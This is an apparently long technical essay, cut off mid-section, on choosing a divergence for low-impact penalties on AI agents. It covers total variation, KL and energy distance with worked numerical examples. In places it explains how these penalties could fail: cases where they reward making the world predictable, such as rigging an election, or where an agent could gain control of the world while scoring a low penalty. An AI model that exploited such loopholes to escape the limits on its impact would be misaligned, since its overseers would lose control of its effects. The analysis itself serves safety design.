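# Choosing a divergence between outcome distributions with and without an agent's action

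## What is compared when doing nothing has many possible outcomes?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's objective and that grows with how much the agent changes the world. It is meant to reduce side effects, meaning damage to things the objective doesn't mention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water in its path because nothing in the reward counts against doing so. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over that vase, but a room contains too many breakable things to list, so an impact penalty applies to change in general.

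The usual way of writing this down comes from Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*:

U = u − μR

U is the whole quantity that the agent maximises. The small u is its ordinary goal, such as filtering spam or making paperclips. R is the penalty, which grows with how much the agent's presence has changed the world, and μ sets how heavily R weighs against u. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u at a level the agent can easily get close to, but they put no cap on R. Without the cap on u, the gain from making more paperclips could always outweigh the penalty for more damage. Armstrong's earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, gives the example of a paperclip maker whose u rises with each clip up to a thousand and then stays flat, so doing further damage to make more clips would not increase u.

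Later proposals use different notation but keep the same form. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, break such a penalty into three design choices: the baseline the world is compared with, the measure of deviation from that baseline, and the scale, which is μ. Armstrong and Levinstein had no safe method for choosing the scale. One could start with μ so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful, but they worried that a single step might take the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

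A penalty can also reduce useful work. In an experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could grant each other favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty on that harm cut its rate among the "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The experimenters knew in advance which harm to penalize. A general impact penalty doesn't specify harms in advance, so its effect depends heavily on the comparison used in R.

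### Doing nothing as a baseline

The simplest comparison is with the world as it stood when the agent started, but this fails when anything else in the world changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent has an unrelated task. Under two of the three penalties tested, an agent judged against the starting state took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Under the same penalties, an agent judged against the world in which it does nothing left the dish alone.

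Armstrong and Levinstein define doing nothing as the agent never having been switched on. They imagine the switch-on signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. The inaction baseline is the probability distribution over worlds given ¬X. The rarity of ¬X doesn't matter, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely its condition is. They acknowledge that if the agent failed to start, its builders would probably try again, so the baseline somehow has to exclude those retries.

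Let Q be this baseline distribution and P the acted distribution, meaning the probabilities of the possible outcomes if the agent takes the action. One can obtain Q by conditioning on the signal having failed, or by intervening, which means imposing inaction on a model of the world and working out what follows. The two methods can give different results, because a failed signal may also be evidence about other things, such as the state of the gas. Choosing a divergence takes P and Q as given, whichever method produced Q.

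No divergence can fix a badly chosen Q, and researchers disagree about how to choose it. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a highway cannot safely do nothing, so Q would include a crash. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that the baseline should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, because the agent does not cause what would have happened anyway. That seems right for assigning responsibility, but it does less to protect the passengers.

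### From one baseline state to a distribution

A distribution over outcomes gives each one a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can observe this distribution for the future of the world, so it has to come from a world model, which may be a hand-built simulator or a predictor that the agent has learned. One runs the model forward from the present with the agent doing nothing and records the outcome. Each run is called a rollout. After ten thousand rollouts, the fraction that ended in a given outcome is an estimate of its probability under Q. Ten thousand more rollouts with the action included give an estimate of P.

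The rollouts can differ because the model contains chance events or because the modeller doesn't know the exact starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) note in *SafeLife 1.0* that even without randomness, a chaotic world has a single inaction state only if one knows the starting state to arbitrary precision. P and Q therefore depend on the model as well as the world, so two agents with different models may assign different penalties to the same action. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, accordingly list a prediction model as a separate ingredient of any impact measure, alongside the default world and the measure itself.

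Using a single state from Q as the baseline causes problems. If the penalty uses one rollout, it may have rained in that rollout but not in reality, and the agent is then penalized for the difference in weather even if it did nothing. Using the most probable outcome avoids the randomness of sampling but ignores every unlikely outcome, including the rare disasters we most want the agent not to make more likely.

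Even so, the literature on side effects has mostly worked with single states. Amodei and colleagues mention a "distribution over future states" in parentheses. Lindner and colleagues write the inaction baseline as a distribution, but the deviation measure in their general formula compares one state with another. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method gives the agent no incentive to interfere with events around it, but the theorem covers only deterministic environments.

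Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife is a grid game for testing side effects, in which cells live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life and "spawners" create new living cells at random. Because of this randomness, they used the whole inaction distribution as the baseline for scoring an agent. To approximate it, they let the board run without the agent and collected 1,000 successive states. They then collected 1,000 states after the end of the agent's run and compared the two collections. Using successive states from one long run assumes that the board is roughly ergodic, which means that a single run eventually passes through the possible states about as often as many separate runs would. This is plausible on a small board, but not in a world where a catastrophe is permanent, because a single run would either stay in the catastrophe once it happened or never reach it. Such a world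 would require separate rollouts.

Comparing P and Q also requires deciding which worlds count as the same outcome. If worlds are described atom by atom, no world in which the agent ran is identical to one in which it did not, so P and Q would have no outcomes in common. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore group worlds into cells, which is called coarse-graining. They suggest defining the cells by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time luminosity at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all of these quantities fall into the same cell. The list cannot include the agent's own electricity consumption, because that would reveal whether the agent was on. The choice of description matters because, as Amodei and colleagues observe, a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing,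 depending on how one represents it.

Once the cells are fixed, we still have to choose a number to express the difference between P and Q. Armstrong and Levinstein considered several candidates and settled on none. Naiff and Goel call only for "some divergence". A divergence is a number that is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

### Three actions and three tests

A small invented example makes the candidates easier to compare. The three possible outcomes are an ordinary year with no loss, a bad year with a loss of 10 units, and a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 units. The agent can do nothing or take one of three actions.

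| | Loss 0 | Loss 10 | Loss 10,000 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (Q) | 0.9 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 1.999 |
| Action A | 0.8991 | 0.0999 | 0.001 | 10.999 |
| Action B | 0.85 | 0.1499 | 0.0001 | 2.499 |
| Action C | 0.9 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 1.999 |

Action A makes the catastrophe ten times as likely by shifting only 0.0009 of probability to it from the ordinary year. Action B shifts 0.05, about 56 times as much, from the ordinary year to a bad one. The average loss rises by 9 under A and by 0.5 under B.

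Action C changes which future occurs but leaves every probability unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein give an example. On the morning of a very close election, the agent makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast decided the election, but any number of other small events could have decided it too, and nobody could have predicted which candidate the apricots would help. In a chaotic world, a great many actions may be like this.

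Using the rise in average loss as the penalty would require the designer to know the right loss for every outcome. A designer who knew that could write the losses into u and would have little need of an impact penalty. The numbers in the table are there to help readers judge the measures. Averages are still useful in theory. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the world without an agent its own transition probabilities, so the baseline is a random trajectory. It defines "baseline value" as the expected value of that trajectory by human preferences, and counts performance below that value as detrimental. The paper's definition averages over the designer's uncertainty about those preferences, which suits a definition of catastrophe but does not supply a penalty that works without any account of what people value.

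An earlier forum post, *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, also uses small cases to judge impact measures, and its author concedes that the "right answer" to some of them may be wrong. The same doubt applies to the three tests used here.

The first question is whether the measure responds to action A, and whether that response is large enough to matter next to its response to B. A penalty that is large for B and close to zero for A would push an agent towards A whenever the two served its goal equally well. People can disagree about how much worse A is than B, but it is hard to see how A could be better.

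The measure should also ignore action C. Every divergence does so when the probabilities are known exactly, because P and Q are then equal. The test is harder to pass for estimates from samples, which are seldom exactly zero, and for comparisons that are not divergences between P and Q, such as the penalty written out in Arbital's *Low impact*, which averages the distance between one sampled world with the action and one without. *Low impact* also raises the objection that ignoring what nobody can foresee could make it acceptable to release a poison as long as one does not know who will be hurt. Releasing the poison would not count as a C in the example, because it makes a loss more likely, whoever suffers it, and so changes the probabilities in the table. The objection does show that the cells have to be chosen so that "somebody falls ill" is an outcome.

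Finally, the agent must be able to estimate the measure from rollouts, since they may be all it has. In 1,000 rollouts of each, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 under Q and 1 under action A. A measure can have good theoretical properties and still depend on probabilities that the agent can't estimate accurately with a practical number of rollouts.

The candidates fall into four families:

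- Total variation is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event.
- KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average, under the first of the two distributions, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities.
- Wasserstein distance is the least total of probability times distance needed to turn one distribution into the other, given a distance between single outcomes.
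- Tail-focused measures look at rare or extreme outcomes: max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which P raises the probability of any event over Q, while conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, which one computes for P and for Q and then compares.

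## Why not average the distance between the two worlds?

Instead of comparing distributions, one could draw a future in which the agent acts and another in which it does nothing, measure the distance between them, and average that distance over many such pairs. This is a pathwise comparison, where a path is a single future.

Two published penalties have this form. One is the penalty in Arbital's *Low impact*. For the other, Naiff and Goel describe each world by a list of numerical features and suggest the "expected max-norm":

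D = E[ maxᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)| ]

Here s is the world with the action, s′ is the baseline world, which may be random, and φᵢ is the i-th feature. The formula takes the largest absolute difference between the two worlds on any feature and averages it over futures. Naiff and Goel give this as an example of a divergence, but in a random world it can be nonzero even when the two distributions are equal.

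### The score of an action that changes no probabilities

In the numerical example, let X be the loss in a future with the action and Y the loss in a future without it. If loss is the only feature, both penalties reduce to E|X − Y|, the average gap in loss. Neither source specifies how to pair the futures, so suppose X and Y are independent.

Under action C, X and Y both follow Q. Most pairs consist of two ordinary years and score zero. About 18% of pairs combine an ordinary year with a bad year, and these add 1.80 to the average. Only 0.018% combine an ordinary year with a catastrophe, but the two are 10,000 units apart, so these pairs add another 1.80. Pairs of a bad year and a catastrophe add 0.20. Action C therefore scores 3.80, although it changes no probabilities. Action B scores 4.20, about nine tenths of which comes from the world's own randomness. Action A scores 12.79, well above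 both.

The noise floor of a measure is its average value when the action has changed nothing. Here it is 3.80, and more rollouts will not reduce it, because the average converges to 3.80. In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley instead average how often each cell of the board is alive before comparing the two sets of averages. With 1,000 states in each set, two samples of the board without the agent still differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, but this noise floor shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of states n grows.

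Adding features raises the pathwise floor. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and two independent futures disagree on any given feature 10% of the time. With 100 independent features, far fewer than the millions or billions Armstrong and Levinstein wanted, the futures disagree on at least one feature in 99.997% of pairs. The expected max-norm is therefore almost 1, its highest possible value, before the agent does anything.

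Armstrong noted the general problem in a footnote to a forum post, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. In the post's example, an agent always takes the do-nothing action, so its state is the same as the baseline state and the penalty is zero. According to the footnote, in a non-deterministic setting the penalty becomes a mixture of impact and environmental randomness.

A constant added to the penalty for every option, including doing nothing, would not change which option the agent prefers. But a designer may well score doing nothing as zero, because it leaves the world as it would have been, and C's penalty is then 3.80 higher than that of inaction. Lindner and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma in environments highly sensitive to the agent's actions. A heavy penalty on everything pushes the agent towards inaction, while lowering its weight permits real side effects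 along with the chaotic changes.

The noise is not constant either. Suppose that Alice has a 60% chance of beating Bob in an election, and that two futures are at distance 1 if different candidates win and 0 otherwise. If the agent does nothing, two independent futures disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If the agent rigs the election for Alice, the resulting future disagrees with the baseline only when Bob wins in the baseline, which has probability 0.4. Rigging the election therefore carries a smaller penalty than leaving it alone, so a pathwise penalty with independent draws can reward an agent for making the world more predictable.

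### Averaging before or after comparing

Armstrong proposed a way to avoid this problem in 2012. He wanted to penalize the difference between the probability of a group of worlds given that the AI runs and its probability given that it does not, and he specified estimating the two probabilities separately before subtracting. Chaos causes trouble if one estimates the difference directly. If I suspect that switching on the AI will move a hurricane to some other part of the world, I know that the difference is large even if I have no idea where the hurricane will go.

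Suppose, for example, that a hurricane will strike one of 100 stretches of coast, each equally likely whether or not the AI runs. If we estimate the probabilities in each world before comparing them, every stretch gets 0.01 in both worlds, and all the differences are zero. If we instead draw one future from each world independently and compare the two, the hurricane strikes different stretches 99% of the time.

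Published accounts of the same penalty differ on whether to average or compare first. Armstrong's later post describes the "twenty billion questions" penalty, his name for the approach with the long list of features, as a difference in the *expected values* of many variables, which averages first. Naiff and Goel formalise the same approach with an expected max-norm, which compares first.

### Which future goes with which

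Independent draws are only one way to pair acted futures with baseline futures. A pairing rule that preserves both P and Q is called a coupling, and the average distance depends heavily on which coupling is used. For action C, the average is 0 if every future is paired with an identical one, and about 4.00 if bad years and catastrophes are always paired with ordinary years. Independent draws give 3.80, which is close to the maximum.

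P and Q do not determine the coupling, and in most real settings no experiment could reveal it. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) illustrates this with an invented tuberculosis trial. Without treatment, one sixth of patients die within a year and the rest keep a latent infection. On strong antibiotics, half recover with side effects and half develop an extensively drug-resistant form of the disease. The trial shows these proportions, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The share of patients who do better with treatment could be anything from a half to two thirds, depending on how the treated and untreated outcomes are paired within patients.

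One repair is to run both futures on the same random numbers, as Krakovna and colleagues argue in an appendix to their 2020 paper on future tasks. Suppose a human walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. If the agent stopped the human every time and broke the vase itself in some other 10% of futures, the chance of a broken vase would still be 10%, so comparing probabilities would not detect the agent's interference. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, would reveal it. Krakovna and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to do this outside simulated environments.

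Even in a simulator, giving both runs the same seed is not enough to keep their random events matched. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains that most epidemic models take all their random numbers from a single stream. Once one run uses a number that the other does not, the two runs can use later numbers for different purposes, and they soon stop resembling each other. The paper's software gives each type of decision a separate stream and matches the draw for each simulated person at each time step. With such matching, an action that had no effect would score zero, but Action C would not, because the matched futures have different winners where the apricots decide the election.

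Another fix is to choose the pairing with the smallest average distance, which gives the Wasserstein distance. C then scores zero, because every future with the action can be paired with an identical future without it. However, the pairing no longer represents what would have happened in a particular case.

### Subtracting the noise

The remaining repair keeps the independent draws and subtracts the noise floor, which can be measured by comparing pairs of baseline futures. Subtracting 3.80 from each score gives the desired results of 0 for C, 0.40 for B and 9.00 for A, but rigging the election for Alice now scores 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08, which rewards the agent for doing it. The subtraction must also account for randomness in the world where the agent acts.

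The energy distance does this:

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X′ is a second, independent draw from the acted distribution, and Y′ is a second draw from the baseline. Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, state that this quantity is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. They call it the squared energy distance and take its square root, which doesn't change the ranking of actions. Rigging the election now scores 0.32. The scores for all three actions are below.

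| | Average gap, acted and baseline futures | Average gap, two acted futures | Average gap, two baseline futures | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 12.794 | 21.774 | 3.798 | 0.016 |
| Action B | 4.198 | 4.548 | 3.798 | 0.050 |
| Action C | 3.798 | 3.798 | 3.798 | 0 |

The formula removes the noise, but it also removes nearly all of A's score, and A now ranks below B. Making a catastrophe ten times as likely also makes outcomes much more variable in the world where the agent acts, and the formula subtracts that variability as if it were noise.

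An identity in Rizzo and Székely's review shows why. For outcomes on a single scale, such as loss, the energy distance is twice the area under the *squared* gap between the two cumulative probabilities. The cumulative probability at a given loss is the chance of losing that much or less. (*Neural Generative Distributional Regression* (2026) uses the same identity to connect the distance with a loss function computed from samples.) Under action A, the gap is 0.0009 from 0 to 10,000. Its square is 0.00000081, and twice that over 10,000 units is about 0.016. Under B, the gap is 0.05, but only from 0 to 10. Its square is 0.0025, and twice that over 10 units is 0.05.

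Energy distance squares changes in probability, so it gives small changes very little weight. If A shifted a tenth as much probability to the catastrophe, it would still raise the average loss by 0.9, more than B does, but its energy distance would fall a hundredfold, to 0.00016.

Raising the distances to a power above 1 makes large ones count for more, and Rizzo and Székely allow any power between 0 and 2. At a power of 1.5, A scores 1.62 and B scores 0.16, so the order reverses. But a smaller shift in probability to the catastrophe would still score below B. A shift of 0.0002, which adds 2 to the average loss, would score 0.08. At a power of exactly 2, the formula compares only averages, so it returns zero for any two distributions with the same mean.

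### What a comparison of distributions leaves out

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give a medical counterpart to the vase example in *Counterfactual harm*. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so if the only outcomes are recovery and death, every divergence from the untreated distribution gives them the same score. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it, whereas the first treatment kills nobody.

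Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a harm term, similar to an impact penalty, from the agent's objective. The term measures how much better off a person would have been under a default action, counting only the cases in which they would have been better off. Computing it requires a causal model, because outcome statistics don't show what would have happened to the same person under the default.

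Counting actual victims also has difficulties. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) consider a drive to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other people, which can change when a child is conceived and therefore who is born. Some of the people born as a result will cause fatal accidents, while others who would have caused them will never exist. Anyone who counts these unforeseeable harms, and gives harms done more weight than benefits conferred, should apparently stay at home, a conclusion MacAskill and Mogensen regard as absurd. The drive is another action C, and comparing distributions does not penalize it as long as it makes fatal accidents no more likely.

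Giving harm extra weight can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a treatment would save 12 patients in a hundred and kill 10 others. A doctor who counts each death caused by treatment as one and a half deaths would withhold it, and two more patients would die. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) point out in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that accepted medical practice doesn't give harm this extra weight. A doctor can meet the standard of care with a treatment that is only as good on average as the alternative, even if some patients end up worse off than they would have been. They also set out another definition of harm, which compares average outcomes among patients who share the same known features.

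This second definition seems the better guide for an impact penalty, since it needs only distributions and can still detect some of the harm that the overall recovery rate hides. If a blood test identified the patients whom the second treatment would kill, comparing P with Q separately for each test result would reveal the harm. But no divergence between P and Q can detect harm to people whom nothing known beforehand could have identified.

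## What does total variation measure, and what does it miss?

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event. An event can be any set of outcomes, such as "a bad year or a catastrophe", so finding TV might seem to require checking every possible set. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give an equivalent formula that avoids this:

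TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all single outcomes x. The two forms agree because the event with the largest difference is the set of all outcomes that the action makes more likely. Both distributions add up to 1, so these outcomes gain as much probability as the others lose. The sum counts both the gain and the loss, so half of it equals the gain. TV has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when no outcome has positive probability under both distributions.

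In the numerical example, the absolute differences for action A add up to 0.0018, so its TV is 0.0009. Action B has a TV of 0.05, and action C, which changes no probabilities, has a TV of 0. TV also works sensibly for the rigged election, where raising Alice's chance of winning from 0.6 to 1 scores 0.4 and leaving the election alone scores 0.

The problem is that total variation scores B's routine shift about 56 times as high as A's tenfold rise in the chance of catastrophe. To match B's score, an action like A would have to raise that chance to 0.0501, about 500 times its baseline. An action that moved a probability of 0.0009 from ordinary years to bad years would score the same as A, although it would raise the average loss by 0.009, compared with 9 for A.

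### Guessing whether the agent acted

TV also measures how easily an observer could detect the action. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent acts, and an observer who knows P and Q sees only the outcome and guesses whether the agent acted. As *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) explains in a review of TV, the guess is right with probability at most ½(1 + TV). For B, the best strategy is to guess that the agent acted only if the year was bad, which is right 52.5% of the time. For A, it is to guess that the agent acted only if there was a catastrophe, which is right 50.045% of the time.

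Armstrong and Levinstein discuss undetectability as a possible definition of low impact. They imagine someone in nineteenth-century London who left no record. If nobody today can tell whether this person existed, they probably had very little impact.

Action A is a counterexample if TV is the measure of detectability. An observer who sees a catastrophe can be about 91% sure that the agent acted, because a catastrophe is ten times as likely under A. But when a coin decides whether the agent acts, a catastrophe happens only about once in 1,800 cases, so this evidence barely improves the observer's average accuracy. A is hard to detect because its effect is rare, not because the effect is small. Armstrong and Levinstein's own formula uses ratios of probabilities instead of differences. It calculates how large a random share of the facts about the future an ideal observer would need to see before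 the expected ratio exceeded ten.

According to Gibbs and Su, TV is also the smallest probability, over all ways of pairing acted futures with baseline futures, that the two futures in a pair differ. *A Practical Introduction to Benchmarking and Characterization of Quantum Computers* (2024) describes this as the share of samples from one distribution that one would have to change to make them fit the other. In 10,000 typical baseline rollouts, one would have to change 9 to match A and 500 to match B.

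Total variation (TV) counts every changed rollout equally. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that TV is a Wasserstein distance with a ground distance of 1 between any two different outcomes. Turning an ordinary year into a bad one therefore adds as much to TV as turning it into a catastrophe.

### What a small TV guarantees

A designer who doesn't know the right loss for each outcome can still get something from TV. Let f be the loss and b the width of its range, meaning the gap between the smallest and largest possible losses. Then

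|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ TV(P, Q) × b

where E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q. *The Likelihood Encoder for Lossy Compression* (2014) lists a version of this among the basic properties of TV. To see why it holds, think of turning Q into P by moving probability between outcomes. The total amount to move is TV, and moving it cannot change the average loss by more than b per unit of probability. The bound holds for every loss function with that range, so the designer needs to know only how far apart the best and worst outcomes are, and not which outcomes are bad.

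In the example, b is 10,000. The bound for A is 9, which equals the rise in average loss because A moves probability from the best outcome to the worst. The bound for B is 500, although the average loss rises by only 0.5. To guarantee that the average loss rises by no more than 1, the designer would have to limit TV to 0.0001. B's TV is 500 times that limit, and much useful work would exceed it too. A limit of 0.05 would allow B, but also an action that raised the average loss by nearly 500.

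The guarantee weakens as the worst outcome gets worse, and it disappears if losses have no upper limit. For example, if the worst outcome is the death of eight billion people, a TV of 0.0009 is compatible with 7.2 million expected deaths.

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals helps explain why TV ranks A below B. They suggest taking a large set of utility functions and penalizing the largest change that the agent's presence makes to the expected value of any of them. They also let the comparison depend on additional facts about the world. If it used no such facts and the set contained every utility function of range 1, the penalty would equal TV, by an identity in Gibbs and Su's review. That set includes functions that nobody holds, and B's score of 0.05 comes from one that assigns a bad year the same utility as a catastrophe. If the set contained only the loss in the table, rescaled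 to a range of 1, A would score 0.0009 and B would score 0.00005. Armstrong and Levinstein want the set to cover roughly what humans might care about, with some other functions added as a precaution. But each unrealistic function added can raise B's score, and choosing realistic ones requires some of the knowledge of human values that an impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

TV helps more with another problem they raise, that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so the total change from a series of steps is at most the sum of the changes at each step. If 100 agents each add 0.0009 to the chance of catastrophe, that chance rises to about 9%, even though every agent stays below a limit of 0.001. A designer could avoid this by setting one budget for all the agents and dividing it among them.

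### Grouping worlds into cells

The example has only three outcomes. If the outcomes are instead exact states of the world, P and Q never overlap, so TV is 1 for every action, from making a cup of tea to destroying a city.

Total variation (TV) can also reach its maximum over a trivial difference in a toy environment. Lindner and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a penalty could apply a divergence to the probabilities of states with and without the agent's actions, though they knew of no implementation. In a grid world without randomness, the state normally includes the agent's own position. If the agent finishes one square from where inaction would have left it, the TV is 1, the same as if it had also broken every vase in the room.

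Armstrong and Levinstein's "twenty billion questions" group worlds into cells so that TV isn't 1 for every action. Continuous variables have to be divided into bins first. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the agent only uses them to estimate the probabilities of cells. They don't need careful definitions either. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the signal would still sort worlds into cells.

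Armstrong and Levinstein want the list of variables to be so broad that an agent could not gain great power without disturbing at least one of them. The list is not meant to describe what people value. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an agent already in control of the world could set every variable however it liked, so the penalty has to deter the agent before it gains that control.

Naiff and Goel conclude that any impact measure needs some specification of what is relevant to humans. They repeat an argument against recording the state of large objects as a way to avoid choosing variables by hand. In this argument, an AI detects that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

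The choice of cells can change TV a lot. *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures* (2018) proves that merging cells never increases TV. If we merge the ordinary year and the bad year into one cell, "no catastrophe", B's score falls from 0.05 to 0 while A's stays at 0.0009. This ranks A and B correctly, but we knew to merge those cells only because we already knew which difference didn't matter.

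Splitting cells has the opposite effect. A lemma in *A homogenization principle for total variation* (2026) implies that, with enough cells, the measured TV can get arbitrarily close to the TV between exact states, which is 1 for an agent that is switched on. An action's score therefore depends on where the designer stops splitting cells, because finer descriptions don't approach a "true" TV between 0 and 1.

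A single badly chosen variable can make the measure useless. Suppose we add the temperature of the agent's computer room to the three outcomes. The room is always warm when the agent runs and is warm 30% of the time otherwise, whatever the loss. Actions A, B and C now all have a TV of exactly 0.7, because the observer's best strategy is to check the temperature, and knowing the loss doesn't improve the guess. The penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer C to A. Adding the agent's own electricity consumption would have the same effect, but Armstrong and Levinstein would allow a whole country's consumption if random variation is likely to hide the agent's share.

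With billions of variables, however, noise in each one may not be enough to keep TV low. Suppose an agent's presence changes the chance of "yes" from 50% to 50.001% on each of twenty billion independent yes-or-no variables. TV for any one variable is 0.00001. But the agent adds about 200,000 to the expected number of yeses, while chance typically moves the total by about 70,000 in either direction. An observer who counted the yeses could usually tell whether the agent was on, and TV for all the variables together is about 0.84. Real variables are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative, but with enough variables TV could be very high even for an agent that has done nothing anyone would care about.

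### The largest difference on any one cell

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula for twenty billion questions is not TV. It is

R = max |P(cell) − Q(cell)|

where the maximum is over single cells. TV takes the maximum over all *sets* of cells. In the numerical example the two give the same scores, because A and B each move probability from one outcome to one other.

Total variation (TV) and R, the largest change in any single cell's probability, can be very different when probability is spread over many cells. Suppose the world would end up in one of a million equally likely cells without the agent, and in one of a million other equally likely cells with it. TV is 1 because nothing that could have happened without the agent can happen with it. But no cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001.

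This is a serious problem for the original proposal, because R can never exceed the largest probability that P or Q gives to any one cell. A hundred yes-or-no variables define about 10³⁰ cells. Armstrong and Levinstein expected that adding variables would quickly make it harder for an agent to find a harmful plan with a low penalty. But if the added variables spread the probability more thinly, the maximum possible penalty falls towards zero, even for harmful plans. R would still be large for an agent that forced the world into one particular cell. But an agent could take over the world without controlling the weather, and if the list included enough weather variables, the resulting futures would be spread over a vast number of cells.

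Armstrong and Levinstein add that "softer" versions of the maximum could work as well. The obvious candidates are the ℓₚ distances, which raise each difference to a power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. At p = 1 this is twice TV, and as p grows it approaches R. Waggoner's *ℓ_p Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) describes the choice of p as a trade-off between counting many tiny differences and counting only the largest.

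Any p above 1 has the same weakness as R, in a milder form. Waggoner proves that if every cell has a small enough probability, two distributions with no cells in common will still be close together. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues make the same point about p = 2 in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010), where the distance can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cells. The table shows the distances between two uniform distributions over separate sets of cells.

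| | A million cells each | 2¹⁰⁰ cells each |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (twice TV) | 2 | 2 |
| p = 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.003 |
| p = 1.5 | 0.016 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| p = 2 | 0.0014 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Largest single difference (R) | 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

A value of p very close to 1 might work for a million cells, but not for the number that Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind. Changing p doesn't help with rare catastrophes either, since B scores about 56 times as much as A at every p. Elsewhere in their paper, they suggest bounded Bregman divergences, a family that includes the square of the p = 2 distance. This squared distance is only two in a million for the two sets of a million cells.

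A more promising change is to compute TV for each variable separately and take the largest value. This version fits Armstrong and Levinstein's picture of the penalty, a many-dimensional box that the agent has to stay inside, better than R does. For the twenty billion slightly shifted variables, the score would be 0.00001 instead of 0.84. An agent that transformed the Shanghai stock exchange would still get a high score, no matter how many other variables were on the list.

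However, this version cannot detect changes in how variables depend on each other. Suppose two power stations each fail on 1% of days, independently, so that both fail on 0.01% of days. If an action makes them always fail together, each still fails on 1% of days and the score is zero, but total blackouts are now a hundred times as common. The designer could add "both stations fail" to the list of variables, but would have to think of it beforehand.

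## What does KL divergence measure, and when is it infinite?

Total variation subtracts probabilities, so raising the chance of a catastrophe from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds only 0.0009 to an action's score. KL divergence divides them instead, so the same change counts as a factor of ten:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all outcomes, and each contributes the logarithm of its ratio, weighted by its probability under P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

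For action A, the catastrophe contributes 0.001 × log 10, or 0.0023. The ordinary year becomes slightly less likely and contributes −0.0009, so the total is 0.0014 nats. Action B scores 0.0122 nats and action C scores 0. B's score is about 9 times A's, compared with 56 times under TV. To match B, an action like A would have to raise the chance of catastrophe to 0.0044, or 44 times its baseline, compared with 500 times under TV. KL divergence still ranks A below B because the factor of ten has a weight of only 0.001. Like TV, it ignores what the outcomes are, so an action that made an equally rare stroke of luck ten times as likely would score the same as A.

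### Evidence that the agent acted

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) interpret KL divergence as an expected amount of evidence. Suppose an observer knows P and Q and watches many independent years, with the agent taking the same action in each. After every year, the observer multiplies a running likelihood ratio by P(x)/Q(x). This factor is how many times more probable that year's outcome x is with the agent's action than without it. The logarithm of the running ratio grows by KL(P‖Q) per year on average.

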